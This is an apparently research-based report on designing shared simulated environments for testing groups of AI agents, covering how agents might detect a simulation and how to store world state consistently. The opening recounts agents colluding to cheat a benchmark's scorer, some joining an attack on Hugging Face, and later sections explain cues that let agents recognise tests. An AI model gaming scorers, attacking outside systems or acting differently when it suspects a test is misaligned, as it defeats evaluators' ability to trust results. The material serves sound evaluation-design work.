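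About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files within a few days. Many had tasks that were impossible because of mistakes in the benchmark, and they looked for ways to get a passing score anyway. On the first evening, they mostly asked questions and requested help, but later messages were mainly about ways to cheat. About 700 eventually joined the attack on Hugging Face, which METR thinks they carried out mainly to learn how the scoring worked.

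As a group, the agents could do things that a lone agent could not. Some gave up their own chance of passing to run an experiment for the rest. One agent assigned work to many others, and 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had at some point received a task that traced back to it. Others set up automatic reports of the occasional waves of resets, when the agents' computer environments restarted. A lone agent would have seen only its own resets.

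The resets also made the agents' views inconsistent. A reset took an agent's memory back to an earlier point, but the messages it had posted since then remained. The agent could therefore find messages it didn't remember writing. The trading company would have the same problem if a tester restarted the buying agent from a morning backup but left the afternoon's emails in the warehouse agent's inbox. The tester would have to restore the mailboxes too, or give the buying agent a believable reason for the gap.

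Separate tests can also become one shared world by accident. Some agents in the incident discovered others with the same task and formed teams with them. If a tester runs ten copies of the trading company at once and the copies share a software repository, two buying agents might meet there. Each would have an account of $10,000, a stock of 100 units and a customer who wants 90. Two identical companies would be a strong cue that both are simulated, even though neither looks strange alone.

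The agents pooled information but were still wrong about the scorer. They had read the paper that describes the benchmark and concluded that the scorer would check their transcripts to see whether they had found each answer in the intended way. OpenAI hadn't implemented that check. According to METR, most of the group's activity in the day or so before the attack went into finding ways around the scorer, and much of that effort was aimed at the nonexistent check. About 95% of the agents were copies of a single research model, which may have made it easier for them to share the mistake.

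The incident is weak evidence about whether groups are good at detecting a simulation. These agents already knew that they were in a benchmark, and they investigated its scoring. Most of them ran on an unusually persistent model that OpenAI never intended to release, and one researcher told METR that the agents had learned in training to collaborate in certain cases. METR also relied heavily on AI models to read the transcripts, and found that these models made errors. Most of the agents that OpenAI launched never took part in the exchange, so the figure of 1,200 agents is not a rate.

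None of these studies compared a group of agents that could talk with a lone agent in the same world to see which recognised the simulation sooner. An experiment with the trading company could keep the contradictory stock figures the same and vary only who can learn about them. The buying and warehouse agents could email each other in one version but not in another. In a third, a single agent would do both jobs and see both figures. Each version would also need a control run with consistent figures, to measure how often agents suspect a test even without a contradiction.

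The silent group provides a baseline, because adding agents raises the chance that at least one becomes suspicious even if they never communicate. If each of three agents has an independent 10% chance of suspecting a test, at least one will do so in about 27% of runs. Only a higher rate among agents that can talk would show that comparing notes made a difference.

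## How much can agents learn by pooling and testing what they see?

A group of agents can learn far more than any one member if each finds a different weak sign of a simulation, but only a little more if they all find the same sign. A contradiction between two agents' views can reveal more than either view alone, and so can a record that disappears on its way from one agent to another. However, current models often fail to combine such evidence, and they can talk each other into false suspicions.

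### Adding up weak cues

The strength of a cue is its likelihood ratio, which is the probability of seeing it in a test divided by the probability of seeing it in deployment. For example, if 30% of supplier emails in simulated companies read a little too smoothly, and 20% of those in real companies do, the ratio for such an email is 1.5.

An agent updates its belief by multiplying its odds by the ratio. If the buying agent starts 20% sure that it is in a test, its odds are 1 to 4, or 0.25. The email raises them to 0.375, a probability of 27%. A ratio of 1 would leave the odds unchanged, and a ratio below 1 would lower them.

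The ratios of independent cues multiply. Cues are independent if, once you know whether the world is a test, seeing one cue doesn't help you predict the others. Suppose the trading company grows to eight agents, and each finds an independent cue with a ratio of 1.5. Their combined ratio is 1.5⁸, or about 25.6, which raises the odds from 0.25 to 6.4 and the belief from 20% to about 86%. A single agent's cue would raise the belief only to about 27%.

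The starting point matters too. Agents that were only 1% sure at first would end up at about 21% with the same eight cues.

### When the cues overlap

Eight agents will seldom find eight independent cues. For example, if one program writes all the supplier emails, the same smooth style appears in every inbox, so the agents' eight observations count as only one cue.

To estimate how much this matters, consider a simple model in which each agent scores how fake its surroundings seem. The scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and their mean is 0 in deployment and d in a test. The average logarithm of one agent's likelihood ratio in a test is then d²/2, so a shift of 0.9 corresponds to a typical ratio of 1.5. Logarithms are convenient because multiplying ratios means adding their logarithms.

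Suppose the scores of any two agents have the same correlation r, which is 0 if the scores are unrelated and 1 if they always move together. The average of n scores then has a variance of (1 + (n − 1)r)/n. If r is 0, this shrinks towards zero as more agents join. If r is above 0, it never falls below r, because averaging doesn't remove a quirk that affects all the agents. So n agents are expected to provide as much evidence as n/(1 + (n − 1)r) independent ones.

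For eight agents with r = 0.5, that is 8/4.5, or about 1.8 agents. The typical combined ratio drops from 25.6 to about 2.1, and the belief from 86% to 34%. The next table gives the typical belief for other groups, with the same starting belief of 20% and ratio of 1.5 per agent.

| Agents | r = 0 | r = 0.2 | r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 27% | 27% |
| 3 | 46% | 37% | 31% |
| 8 | 86% | 49% | 34% |
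| 30 | over 99% | 60% | 35% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 65% | 36% |

With r = 0.5, a thousand agents provide no more evidence than two independent ones. Agents that overlook this overlap and multiply their evidence as if it were independent will be 86% sure when the evidence supports only 34%. They would make the same mistake in a real company whose suppliers happen to write smooth emails.

Several researchers have applied the Kish effective sample size, a formula from survey statistics, to groups of language models. It is n/(1 + (n − 1)r), where n is the number of models and r is the average correlation between their errors. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences relate, for instance whether one contradicts the other. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the nine models equivalent to about 2.2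 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced less than one such case. When all nine agreed, they were wrong about 9% of the time.

Copies of one model are especially likely to find the same things odd because they share the same training. In *SynthAVE* (2026), which used 21 model configurations to check product labels, errors correlated at 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families. But models from different companies can also share many errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, compared models that judge which of two responses is better. Three leading models from different companies had an average error correlation of 0.56, which made them equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. The error correlation between leading models and small open-weight ones was only 0.07. A test that mixes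 strong and weak models may therefore give the group more independent evidence than eight copies of the best model would.

*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) attributes the overlap in models' errors to the question they are answering. When small models made rough numerical estimates, thirty answers from different models were equivalent to about 1.65 independent ones. But after the researchers subtracted the average error on each question, the remaining errors of models on the same team were almost unrelated. In a shared world, every agent faces the same simulator, so the simulator causes shared errors as the question did here, and random variation between copies of a model won't offset them.

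All of these correlations come from grading and estimation, so a tester can't use them to determine how strongly suspicions correlate in a simulated company. The correlation could also differ between tests and deployment. In *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, Li and Hai (2026) model voting with a correlation that can differ between good and bad cases. Using 174,384 votes from 28 language models, they predicted committees' losses more accurately when they accounted for correlated errors. A tester who wants a value for r should probably measure it in both tests and deployment.

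### Ordinary views that don't fit together

The multiplication rule fails for a joint cue such as the trading company's two stock counts. The counts of 100 and 80 each have a ratio of about 1 on their own, so multiplying the ratios also gives about 1. The correct ratio is the probability of seeing the pair in a test divided by the probability of seeing it in deployment.

How strongly a mismatch between two lookups suggests a simulation depends on how often the same mismatch occurs in deployment. If two lookups disagree without explanation 20% of the time in the simulation and 2% of the time in real companies, a mismatch has a likelihood ratio of 10. It would raise an agent's belief that it is in a simulation from 20% to 71%, about as much as five or six independent cues with a ratio of 1.5 each. If real stock systems also disagreed 20% of the time, a mismatch would not help the agents distinguish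 simulation from deployment.

Matching counts are also evidence, but much weaker. With the same figures, a match has a ratio of 0.80/0.98, or about 0.82, which lowers the belief from 20% to 17%. About eleven matches are needed to cancel one mismatch.

Agents that share only their mismatches will overestimate how strongly those mismatches suggest a simulation. Eight agents form 28 pairs. If each pair compares one lookup and the results are independent, at least one mismatch will appear in nearly every simulated company and in 43% of real ones. Finding at least one mismatch is therefore only 2.3 times as likely in a simulated company as in a real one. To use all the evidence from their comparisons, the agents would also have to report how many lookups matched.

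Agents who pool what they see can sometimes detect a simulation because their views agree too closely. Security researchers have seen this with honeypots, which are decoy computers that defenders set up to waste attackers' time or study their methods. *Remote Physical Device Fingerprinting* (Kohno, Broido and Claffy, 2005) showed how to recognise a computer over the internet by its clock. Every clock runs slightly fast or slow, and the researchers found that the error stays roughly constant for one machine but can differ between machines, even among 69 seemingly identical PCs. They then tested a decoy network of 200 simulated computers, half running Linux and half running Windows. The timestamps showed that a single machine was almost certainly answering for all 200.

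One of those clocks alone might have passed for real, since every clock drifts a little. A simulated company could have the same problem if its bank, supplier and parcel service all slowed down at the same moments because one overloaded simulator was answering for all three.

Repairing one view can also make it disagree with another. In *Compatibility is Not Transparency* (2007), Garfinkel, Adams and colleagues argued that a program designed to detect a virtual machine, a computer imitated in software, could always tell it from real hardware. Some operations take longer on a virtual machine. It can hide the delay by slowing its own clock, but that clock then disagrees with others on the network. Adding random noise to the clocks creates another irregularity that the program can measure.

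A builder who wants realistic stock errors can make the same mistake by adding a separate miscount to each agent's view. Each view becomes more realistic, but the two contradict each other. The miscount belongs in the world-state store, where every agent's lookup will reflect it.

Garfinkel and colleagues nevertheless thought that defenders worried too much about detection. Companies were moving their real work to virtual machines, so malicious software that avoided virtual machines would miss many valuable targets. The signs of a virtual machine were still there, but they had become common in real use, so their likelihood ratio moved closer to 1. Similarly, as real suppliers let AI write their emails, smooth writing becomes weaker evidence that a supplier is simulated.

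### Writing something and reading it back

Besides comparing what their work happens to show them, the agents can act on the world and check whether the result appears where it should. This tends to be more informative than watching, because they know in advance what the result should be. Many different sales or accidents could explain why the warehouse agent reads a stock count of 80. But if the buying agent files an order under a previously unused number and the accounts agent can't find it, there are few innocent explanations.

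Suppose a new record fails to appear in 1% of such attempts in deployment, because of a late update, and in 50% of attempts in a simulation where a separate language model answers each agent. A missing record is then 50 times as likely in the simulation, so an agent that put the probability of being in one at 20% should raise it to 93%. If the record appears instead, the probability falls to 11%, and after five independent successes it is below 1%.

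A single active check can be powerful even without a second agent. In *Bitter Harvest*, Vetterl and Clayton (2018) scanned the internet for honeypots, which are decoys that imitate real systems, and found 7,605 of them, built with nine different programs. They could identify a honeypot with one packet because honeypots relied on standard software libraries, which follow internet protocols in slightly different ways from the systems being imitated. At the setting where the two error rates were equal, the method missed 1.8% of honeypots and wrongly flagged 1.8% of other systems, giving a positive result a likelihood ratio of about 54. Vetterl and Clayton thought that trivial patches couldn't fix the problem because it came from how these honeypots were built.

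Ordinary office work is full of checks like these, so agents run them even when they aren't suspicious. Every purchase order gets a new number, which later appears on the supplier's confirmation, the delivery note and the invoice. If the simulator loses the number along the way, the agents will notice because they can't do their jobs.

For such a check to find nothing unusual, the world-state store and its renderers have to match the deployed system in several ways:

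- A record must survive once the software has confirmed it. It stays until somebody changes or deletes it, even if the test restarts in between, and a deleted record doesn't come back.
- Names, numbers and amounts must come back exactly. A renderer can phrase a supplier's email as it likes, but it has to copy the order number character by character, unless the deployed software would alter it, for instance by dropping a leading zero.
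- Other agents must be able to see the record as soon as they could in deployment, even if they learn its number from a colleague's email.
- The record must appear in every place where the deployed system would show it, such as search results and the edit history. It must stay hidden from agents without permission to see it, and from other copies of the test.
- A lookup of something that doesn't exist must fail. A real database returns an error or an empty result for an order number that nobody has used, but a language model that imitates the database may invent a plausible order.

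Several agents might also look up the same item at about the same time. The answers they get should differ only as much as the deployed system's consistency model allows. A simulator that makes up each answer separately can fail this check even when no agent has changed any data. It can also produce related figures that don't match, such as a list of payments and a balance that should equal their total.

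A tester can try all of this before the agents do, using scripted clients to write and read unique values through every application and a history checker like the one described earlier to look for violations.

### Decoys run by language models

Honeypot builders have begun using language models to simulate decoy systems, and they have run into several problems that shared worlds also face. *Design and Development of an Intelligent LLM-based LDAP Honeypot* (2025) reports that in earlier work, the models responded slowly enough to alert an attacker and had trouble giving the correct date and time.

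Bridges, Mitchell and colleagues (2025) concluded in a review of the field, *SoK*, that an intelligent attacker can still recognise these decoys. One old giveaway is a machine that doesn't match its description, such as a small household device that appears to run several databases. A language model can write more convincing files and replies, but someone still has to make sure they are consistent with each other. Bridges and colleagues suggest using fixed, programmed responses alongside the model. *LLMHoney* (2025) takes this approach by keeping a controlled record of the system's state and calling the model for uncommon commands.

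There is little evidence on how well such designs work against capable attackers. Bridges and colleagues report that most trials on the open internet attract simple scripts and that the studies with human users are small. They consider AI agents the most suitable opponents for these honeypots. The older work on clocks and packets is stronger evidence that small technical differences can expose a decoy, although it involved human experts who knew what to look for.

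### How a false suspicion spreads

Agents can also become convinced that a real company is fake, or correctly conclude that a simulated one is fake, but for reasons unrelated to its faults. The studies below did not test these beliefs, but they show how readily agents adopt other claims from each other.

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks*, put five honest agents in a group with one instructed to promote a false claim. The agents exchanged messages, kept private memories and searched a small simulated web. Any agent that accepted the claim also published an article supporting it, which the others could find. The ten models accepted at most 9.1% of the 540 claims when asked directly and alone. After ten rounds of interaction, the honest agents accepted between 33.7% and 96.0%, depending on the model and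 on who could message whom. Claude Opus 5's acceptance rate rose from 0.6% to an average of 39.9%.

Removing the agent that started the rumour barely helped. In two small models, acceptance changed by less than one percentage point over the next five rounds. In one comparison, 84.4% of agents accepted the claims when nobody intervened. Reminding the agents to think independently lowered this to 79.7%, articles refuting the claims lowered it to 57.1%, and a correction sent to every agent lowered it to 27.8%.

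A tester who quietly corrects a stock figure halfway through a run therefore can't assume the agents' suspicion will go away. An email to all staff about a broken pallet would probably do more to dispel it, provided the world-state store also records the broken pallet. Restarting all the agents and the world from an earlier point is safer still.

*Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents* (Banerjee and Moghaddas, 2026) measured how an agent's belief depends on the number of peers who share it. Small models were told how many of their ten peers had accepted a claim about the next day's temperature. As that number rose, the models' probability of accepting the claim followed an S-shaped curve. For one plausible claim, the probability reached 50% with three expert peers, but with more than nine when the peers were unreliable.

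The multiplication rule also produces an S-shaped curve if an agent treats each peer's opinion as separate evidence. With a starting belief of 20% and a ratio of 1.5 per peer, the fourth peer raises the belief past 50%. But peers' opinions are rarely separate. If the buying agent suspects a simulation, and the accounts agent agrees only because the buying agent said so, the warehouse agent hears two opinions based on one observation. Banerjee and Moghaddas also simulated groups of 30 agents and found that a complete consensus persisted after they removed the pressure that had created it.

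False claims sometimes die out. In *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs*, Jamshidi (2026) had groups of six agents discuss general knowledge questions and estimated a reproduction number for false claims, as epidemiologists do for diseases. A claim keeps spreading if the number is above 1 and dies out if it is below 1. The number was 0.34 without interference, but rose to 1.04 when Jamshidi planted false claims and to 1.21 when the agent that judged the answers was corrupt. Under attack, claims also spread further in groups where a few well-connected agents passed on most of the messages.

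The errors in Jamshidi's undisturbed groups may have faded because models can already answer many general knowledge questions. Yu and colleagues used claims about invented things, so their agents had little to check the claims against. An agent that questions whether its employer exists is probably closer to Yu's case. If the warehouse agent raises a doubt in passing, it may fade, but the other agents could come to accept it if a manager's agent, which writes to everybody, repeats it.

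### Evidence that agents leave unused

Many contradictions in a shared world will go unnoticed because no agent has a reason to look for them. *Say Shibboleth* (2026) cites an attacking agent that identified honeypots in 97% of cases when its instructions included specific clues, but in 19% without them. The clues may have given the agent knowledge as well as a reason to look, but without them it overlooked most of the evidence available to it.

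Another problem is that agents in a group often don't share facts that only they know. Li, Naito and Shirado (2025), in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, tested this with 65 decisions. In one, four agents choose where to send people in an emergency. All four know the same seven facts, which favour a wrong choice, and each also knows one fact that the others don't, for instance that a dam upstream is about to release water. They can find the safe place only by combining these extra facts. Across 15 models, groups chose correctly 30.1% of the time, while single agents with all the facts did so 80.7% of the time.

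The agents could reason well enough once they had all the facts. On 18 of the tasks, GPT-4.1 groups succeeded 3.7% of the time in normal discussion and 92.6% when every agent had to start by disclosing everything it knew. Larger groups seemed to do worse. Discussion improved accuracy by 35 percentage points with three agents and by less than one with seven, although most group sizes had only a handful of tasks. Human groups have the same weakness. *Consilience* (2026) cites a review of many experiments in which people spent much more time discussing facts they all knew than facts only one of them knew.

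A joint cue is easy to miss. The buying agent cannot tell that its count of 100 is unusual, so it has no reason to mention the count unless an order makes the agents talk about stock.

Builders shouldn't rely on this weakness, though. The models in these groups are now old, and the best of them, Gemini 2.5 Pro, already chose correctly 67% of the time. A simple procedure also raised GPT-4.1's success rate from 3.7% to 80%. Li, Naito and Shirado had each agent share one or two relevant facts and give a reason why the leading option might be wrong, then sum up the strongest evidence before voting. Companies have good reasons to give their agents a procedure like this for ordinary work, and it would also reveal conflicting stock counts.

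## Where should the true state of the world be kept?

A shared test should keep the true state of its world in one store that ordinary software controls. A language model can interpret unusual requests and word the replies, but it shouldn't be the only record of what happened. Some builders instead keep the state in a model's context, and others write code for the whole world.

One tool call is enough to compare these designs. The warehouse agent ships 20 units at $30 each for order 417. This should reduce the stock from 100 to 80, change the order's status to "shipped", and add a $600 invoice to the ledger. A minute later, the buying agent looks up the stock.

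### State in a language model's context

A language model that simulates the whole company might reply "Order 417 shipped" to the warehouse agent, but nothing records the new stock of 80. When an agent next asks for the stock level, the model has to work it out from the starting stock and everything in the conversation since.

*OccuBench* uses this design, and its results depend heavily on which model simulates the world. Eight agents attempted the same 382 tasks under three simulators. On average, they completed 67.9% of the tasks with Gemini 3 Flash as the simulator, 63.4% with Qwen 3.5 Plus and 29.3% with GPT-5.2. GPT-5.2 was the best of the eight agents under every simulator, so a model that does tasks well may still simulate the world badly.

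In one task, the agent had to move a patient into the exam room that another patient had just left. GPT-5.2 invented two extra empty rooms, and the agent failed because it used one of them. In another task, GPT-5.2 omitted the database specialist the agent needed from a staff list. It also refused a product return because the return period had expired, although the task's specification contained no such check. The refusal was arguably sensible, since the order listed a 30-day return period, but a shared world would be inconsistent if one agent's simulator applied the rule and another's did not.

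Part of the drop may come from how the builders chose the tasks. They had checked that each task was solvable with Gemini 3 Flash as the simulator, and a different simulator can make a solvable task impossible.

Liu and colleagues isolated one part of the simulator's job, which is to update the state after a single call. Their benchmark has 400 samples from 167 environments. For each sample, a model receives the complete current state, the tool call and the tool's program code, and has to predict the reply and the new state. When something had to change, the seven models got the new state right in only 10% to 23% of cases. A larger set with 100 samples for each number of changes shows where accuracy falls:

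| Changes the call should make | Correct new states, lowest to highest model |
|---|---|
| 0 | 98–100% |
| 1 | 53–81% |
| 2 | 22–39% |
| 3 (as in the shipment) | 0–30% |
| 5 | 1–6% |

Extended reasoning helped little on the original samples. DeepSeek-V3.2 improved from 10% to 19% on calls that change something, but no model got above 25%. About a quarter of the failures with three or more changes involved a value that the code generates when it runs, such as a timestamp, which no model could have predicted from the inputs.

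The replies often looked right even when the state was wrong. For four of the models, 50% to 64% of the wrong updates with three or more changes came with exactly the right reply. The warehouse agent would read that order 417 had shipped, but nothing in the reply would show that the stock was still 100.

A model that keeps the state in its context has a harder task than the models in this benchmark, because it must also reconstruct the current state from the conversation. Newer models may do better at both the benchmark's task and this reconstruction, since the models tested, such as GPT-5.4, are a generation behind the best of late 2026.

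### One session for each agent

A better model doesn't help if each agent has its own simulating session. The buying agent's session has no record of the shipment, so 100 is the best answer it can give. Separate sessions will make such errors nearly every time one agent looks up something that another has changed, while a single session makes them some of the time.

Separate sessions also fill gaps independently. Suppose two agents ask about the same ten details missing from the company's description, such as the carrier's name. If their sessions choose the same answer for each detail 90% of the time, they will agree on all ten in only about 35% of runs.

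The tester could send every agent's calls through one shared session, which would then contain the record of the shipment. But the session would also contain every agent's private mail, and the model would have to track which agent is allowed to see what. The session would grow with each added agent, so the model would have more text to search for the current stock.

### Coded rules over a database

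With coded rules, a short function handles the shipment. It checks that order 417 is still open and that 20 units are available. It then subtracts the units, changes the status and adds the invoice in one transaction, and returns a fixed reply. When the buying agent looks up the stock, it reads the same record and sees 80 units. If the deployed system sometimes returns outdated figures, the code can return them at the same rate.

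Problems arise when an agent makes a request that nobody planned for. For example, the warehouse agent might ask the carrier to take half the order today and hold the rest until the customer pays. The builder can add a rule for split shipments, but the next agent may want to swap the goods for a similar item, which would need another rule.

Ahmed and Khalil (2026) gave up on coded rules for this reason, as they describe in *Memphis*, a case study from November. They had let GPT-6.1 Sol direct two human workers in Cairo over chat for five shifts, with 7,000 Egyptian pounds to build as many USB desk lamps as possible, and the result was two lamps. They then used the chats to build Memphis, a simulation of the first two shifts, in which an agent manages simulated workers and is scored on the number of working lamps it delivers.

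In early versions, a rule engine held the state of the city. Language models translated the agent's messages into a fixed set of worker actions and wrote the workers' replies. Every round of checks turned up a new case that the rules didn't cover, such as a worker who kept searching a district after the agent had told him to stop. Each fix added a special case and sometimes broke something else. The next version had a smaller coded core, and the agent scored zero in its first four finished trials.

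Ahmed and Khalil then replaced the engine with a single language model, the world model, which simulates the workers, the shops and the rest of the city. The remaining 2,043 lines of Python mainly handle the clock, the budget and the random draws that determine when a worker makes a mistake.

### Facts fixed in advance

The world model could handle unexpected requests, but it filled in missing details differently from one trial to the next. In one early trial, it made the delivery address impossible for the workers to find without the internet, and 14 finished lamps never arrived. In another, the workers found it without trouble. The remedy was to specify that the address is an ordinary street next to a named mall.

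Memphis now has a facts file of about 195 KB for each version of the city. It covers the 23 businesses that the real workers or their AI manager dealt with, including the stock and prices that the workers saw. If an agent might ask about something nobody observed, a program draws a value for it from a plausible range before the trial starts. The world model's instructions forbid adding a shop, item, price or service. Each call to the world model starts a new session, so it relies on the facts file, the original chats and its own notes about the trial.

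A separate instance of Claude Opus 5.5 audited the ten final GPT-6.1 Sol trials and read every call to the world model. It judged seven trials fair, meaning nothing outside the agent's control had changed the number of lamps. It judged two mostly fair and one partly fair. In the partly fair trial, a technician refused three times to commit to another batch of wiring, although the facts file gave him the capacity. The auditor estimated about a 45% chance that this lowered the score.

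The auditor also estimated how many lamps each trial would have produced without the simulator's errors. With a page of advice, the agent delivered 9.2 lamps on average, and the auditor's estimate was 0.30 higher. Without advice, the agent delivered 1.0, and the estimate was 0.19 higher. The estimated effect of the errors was therefore small compared with the effect of the advice.

These results probably overstate somewhat how well the simulator works, because Ahmed and Khalil kept changing it until a round passed their audit conditions, and they used the same five versions of the city throughout. But they then ran the simulator unchanged with Claude Opus 5.5 as the agent, and the auditor judged 24 of 30 trials fair. The auditor can also be wrong. A reviewer who checked four of the audits agreed with three verdicts and fully accepted 13 of the 19 findings.

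An audit that compares a trial with the facts file can't detect a mistake in the file. The real technicians missed three of five promised times. In the facts file, only one technician was ever late, and the simulated technicians who did the wiring kept all 20 of their promises. Ahmed and Khalil found this mismatch by comparing how often setbacks occurred in the simulation and in the chats.

The world model's notes were another weak point. They recorded what had happened but not the rules for each shop or person, and the model sometimes treated its own earlier inventions as facts. This probably explains the technician's refusals. A newer version makes the model quote each fact it applies, but none of the published results come from it.

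Memphis tests only one agent, so a note that changes from the original fact can make the simulated world inaccurate without agents contradicting each other. In the trading company, the warehouse agent may have read the original fact before the note changed. It will then still have the old version in its context when the buying agent reports the new one.

### How much can simulator errors change a score?

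Ahmed and Khalil prove a limit on how far a simulator's errors can move an agent's average score, which they call Proposition 1:

|J_P(π) − J_P̂(π)| ≤ R_max × Σ E[ε(hₜ, aₜ)]

The symbols have the following meanings:

- π is the agent's policy, the rule by which it chooses actions from what it has seen.
- P is the real environment and P̂ is the simulator. J_P(π) and J_P̂(π) are the agent's expected scores in each.
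- R_max is the highest possible score, and the lowest is zero.
- hₜ is everything that the agent and the world have done up to step t, and aₜ is the agent's next action. The sum Σ runs over all H steps, from t = 0 to t = H − 1.
- ε(hₜ, aₜ) is the simulator's error at that step. It is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and P̂ give to any event that could come next.
- E is the average over the histories and actions that this agent would produce in the real environment.

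The proof runs the two worlds side by side. As long as their histories match, the agent acts the same in both. At each step, the random outcomes can be paired so that the worlds diverge with probability ε. After they diverge, the scores can differ by at most R_max. Adding up the probabilities of diverging at each step gives the bound.

Suppose a test of the trading company has a score between 0 and 1 and takes 200 tool calls. If the error ε is 0.1% at every call, the simulated and real scores differ by at most 0.2 on average. If it is 1%, the bound is 2, which is useless because the scores can't differ by more than 1. Ahmed and Khalil did not estimate ε, so they can't quantify the error in their lamp counts.

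The bound still helps show where accuracy matters, because it weights each error by how often the agent reaches the situation where it occurs. A simulator can therefore be poor at things that no agent tries. The proof also works for several agents if the history includes everything that all of them have done and seen. More agents usually make more calls, so more errors can add up. Separate simulating sessions do especially badly by this measure because they can get stock levels wrong, and agents look those up often. If the real software reliably returns 80 after the shipment and the buying agent's session returns 100, ε at that step is close to 1.

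Ahmed and Khalil trace the error to three sources. Bias is the world model's departure from the facts it received. Estimation error comes from observing something only a few times, and shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of observations. Coverage error affects situations that nobody observed. In the final trials with GPT-6.1 Sol, between 67% and 75% of the log entries that named a business included only businesses from the real attempt, and even these figures overstate how much of the simulation is based on observed facts. A world-state store can reduce bias, but reducing the other two errors requires more observation of the real world.

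### A store with a language model as renderer

Memphis lets the world model write its own notes, and no program checks them against the facts. In a stricter design, the model proposes changes and ordinary software accepts or rejects them. Trace2Env, presented in *From Traces to Agentic Worlds* (Long, Chen and colleagues, 2026), uses this design to simulate software that testers can't run. It takes rules and examples from recorded sessions and keeps a separate record of the current state.

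In a version of this design for several agents, the shipment would go through six steps:

1. Read the state. The software looks up order 417, its price and the stock of 100, and notes the version number of each record.
2. Filter by permission. It removes anything that the warehouse agent may not see.
3. Render. The language model receives the call and the remaining records. It drafts a reply and a list of changes: reduce the stock by 20, set the order's status to "shipped" and add an invoice for $600.
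4. Validate. The software applies the changes to a copy of the state. It checks that each field exists, may change and has the right type, and that every invariant still holds, for instance that the stock is not negative.
5. Commit. If the copy passes and nobody has changed the records since the first step, the software saves all the changes at once and sends the reply. If somebody has changed them, it starts again.
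6. Log. It stores the call, the changes, the reply and their place in the order of events, so that a checker can examine the history later.

The buying agent's lookup then starts from a stored figure of 80, whichever model or session words the answer.

Leaving a secret out of a model's prompt protects it more reliably than telling the model to keep it, because a model can't reveal something it never received. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) divides information this way in a simulated market for AI models. Language models play the companies, funders and regulator, while fixed rules handle scoring and changes of state. Everyone sees public information such as benchmark scores, but each company's strategy is visible only to that company. The simulation also holds a ground truth, such as each model's true capability, which never enters any actor's prompt.

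In the trading company, the price list would be public and the buying agent's notes on a negotiation would be private. A broken pallet would be hidden until an agent inspects the right aisle, and the software would then add it to that agent's view. The validation step must have access to the complete state, including the hidden parts. For example, it might have to check a shipment against a customer's credit limit that the warehouse agent isn't allowed to see.

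Trace2Env accepts only typed changes, such as "set", "increment", "decrement" and "delete", and only to fields that its schema declares. The type of change can matter when agents act at the same time. Suppose two agents both read a stock of 100, then one ships 20 units and the other ships 10. If they set the stock to 80 and 90, the second change overwrites the first unless the software compares version numbers. If they decrement it by 20 and 10, the stock ends at 70 in either order.

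A separate prompt, the state tracker, turns recorded interactions into typed changes. A builder could use it to start a test from a record of a real morning's work. Long and colleagues instruct the tracker to copy values exactly and to treat anything missing from the record as unknown, since a file that nobody has opened may still exist. During a simulation, the model can also reread the exact text of an earlier reply instead of relying on a summary. Treating missing entries as unknown suits a computer whose contents are only partly recorded, but it would be wrong for the trading company's order table, where looking up an unused order number should fail. The builder therefore has to mark which tables are complete.

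When a change is invalid, Trace2Env by default discards the changes but still returns the drafted reply. This would also be dangerous in a shared world, because the warehouse agent could read that its order had shipped while the stock stayed at 100. A shared world should instead make the model draft the reply again, or return the error that the real software would give.

Long and colleagues tested the system on ALFWorld, a text game about household tasks. Their agent completed 93% of the tasks in the real game. When a language model simulated the game from a prompt alone, the agent seemed to complete 97%, but only 3% of the tasks succeeded when the researchers replayed its actions in the real game. With Trace2Env, it completed 88% in the simulation and 85% in the replay. The advantage was smaller in SciWorld, a simulated science lab, where 60% of tasks succeeded in the replay with Trace2Env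 and 45% with the prompted model.

In one ALFWorld task, the agent tried to put down a tissue box with a command that the game doesn't support. The prompted model simulating the game accepted the command, and its later responses were consistent with that mistake, so checking the simulation for contradictions would not have caught it.

These comparisons changed several things at once, so they can't show how much the stored state contributed. When Long and colleagues removed only the state tracking in a test on terminal commands, the score fell from 64.9 to 63.9, a difference barely larger than its standard error. But the model also saw the full session history, which made the stored state less necessary. All of their tests used a single task agent.

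Trace2Env also needed about five model calls for each reply in the terminal test. For a routine shipment, a coded function can replace the model in the third step and get the arithmetic right every time. The model can then handle the emails, phone calls and odd requests that made coded rules hard to maintain in Memphis.

### What a store cannot prevent

A renderer can describe one correct record in two incompatible ways. After the shipment, it might report 80 units in stock to the warehouse agent and send the buying agent the message "20 units left". The message is true in the sense that 20 units have left the building, but the buying agent will probably think that 20 remain.

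The builder can fix both the number and the wording for important quantities, such as "80 units on hand", and have the software insert the phrase into the reply. Trace2Env uses fixed templates when they are available. If two agents open the same document, the software should return the same stored text instead of having the model write it again.

The renderer might also add a detail that the store doesn't contain. When confirming the shipment, it could say that a driver called Omar collected the goods at three. The validation step won't detect this, because Omar appears in the reply but not in the list of changes. If the accounts agent later asks the carrier who collected the goods, it may get a different name.

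A second model could list the factual claims in each draft so that the software can compare them with the store before sending the reply. If a claim contradicts the store, the renderer must rewrite the reply. If a claim is new and harmless, such as the driver's name, the software can save it as a fact so that the carrier later gives the same name. The software must save new facts before it sends the reply, or another agent could ask about the driver in between and get a different name.

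This check is easier if the renderer names its sources. Trace2Env requires the model to cite the records it relied on and to state what it couldn't establish. These citations, like the quotations in the newer version of Memphis, help an auditor trace a claim, but a model can still cite the right record and misread it.

The check should also look for changes that appear in the reply but not in the list. Liu and colleagues' results suggest that such omissions will be common. If the reply says that order 417 has shipped, the list must contain the new status, the lower stock and the invoice. The software can enforce this with a rule that no order may have the status "shipped" without a matching stock movement and invoice.

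## When should a test run real software?

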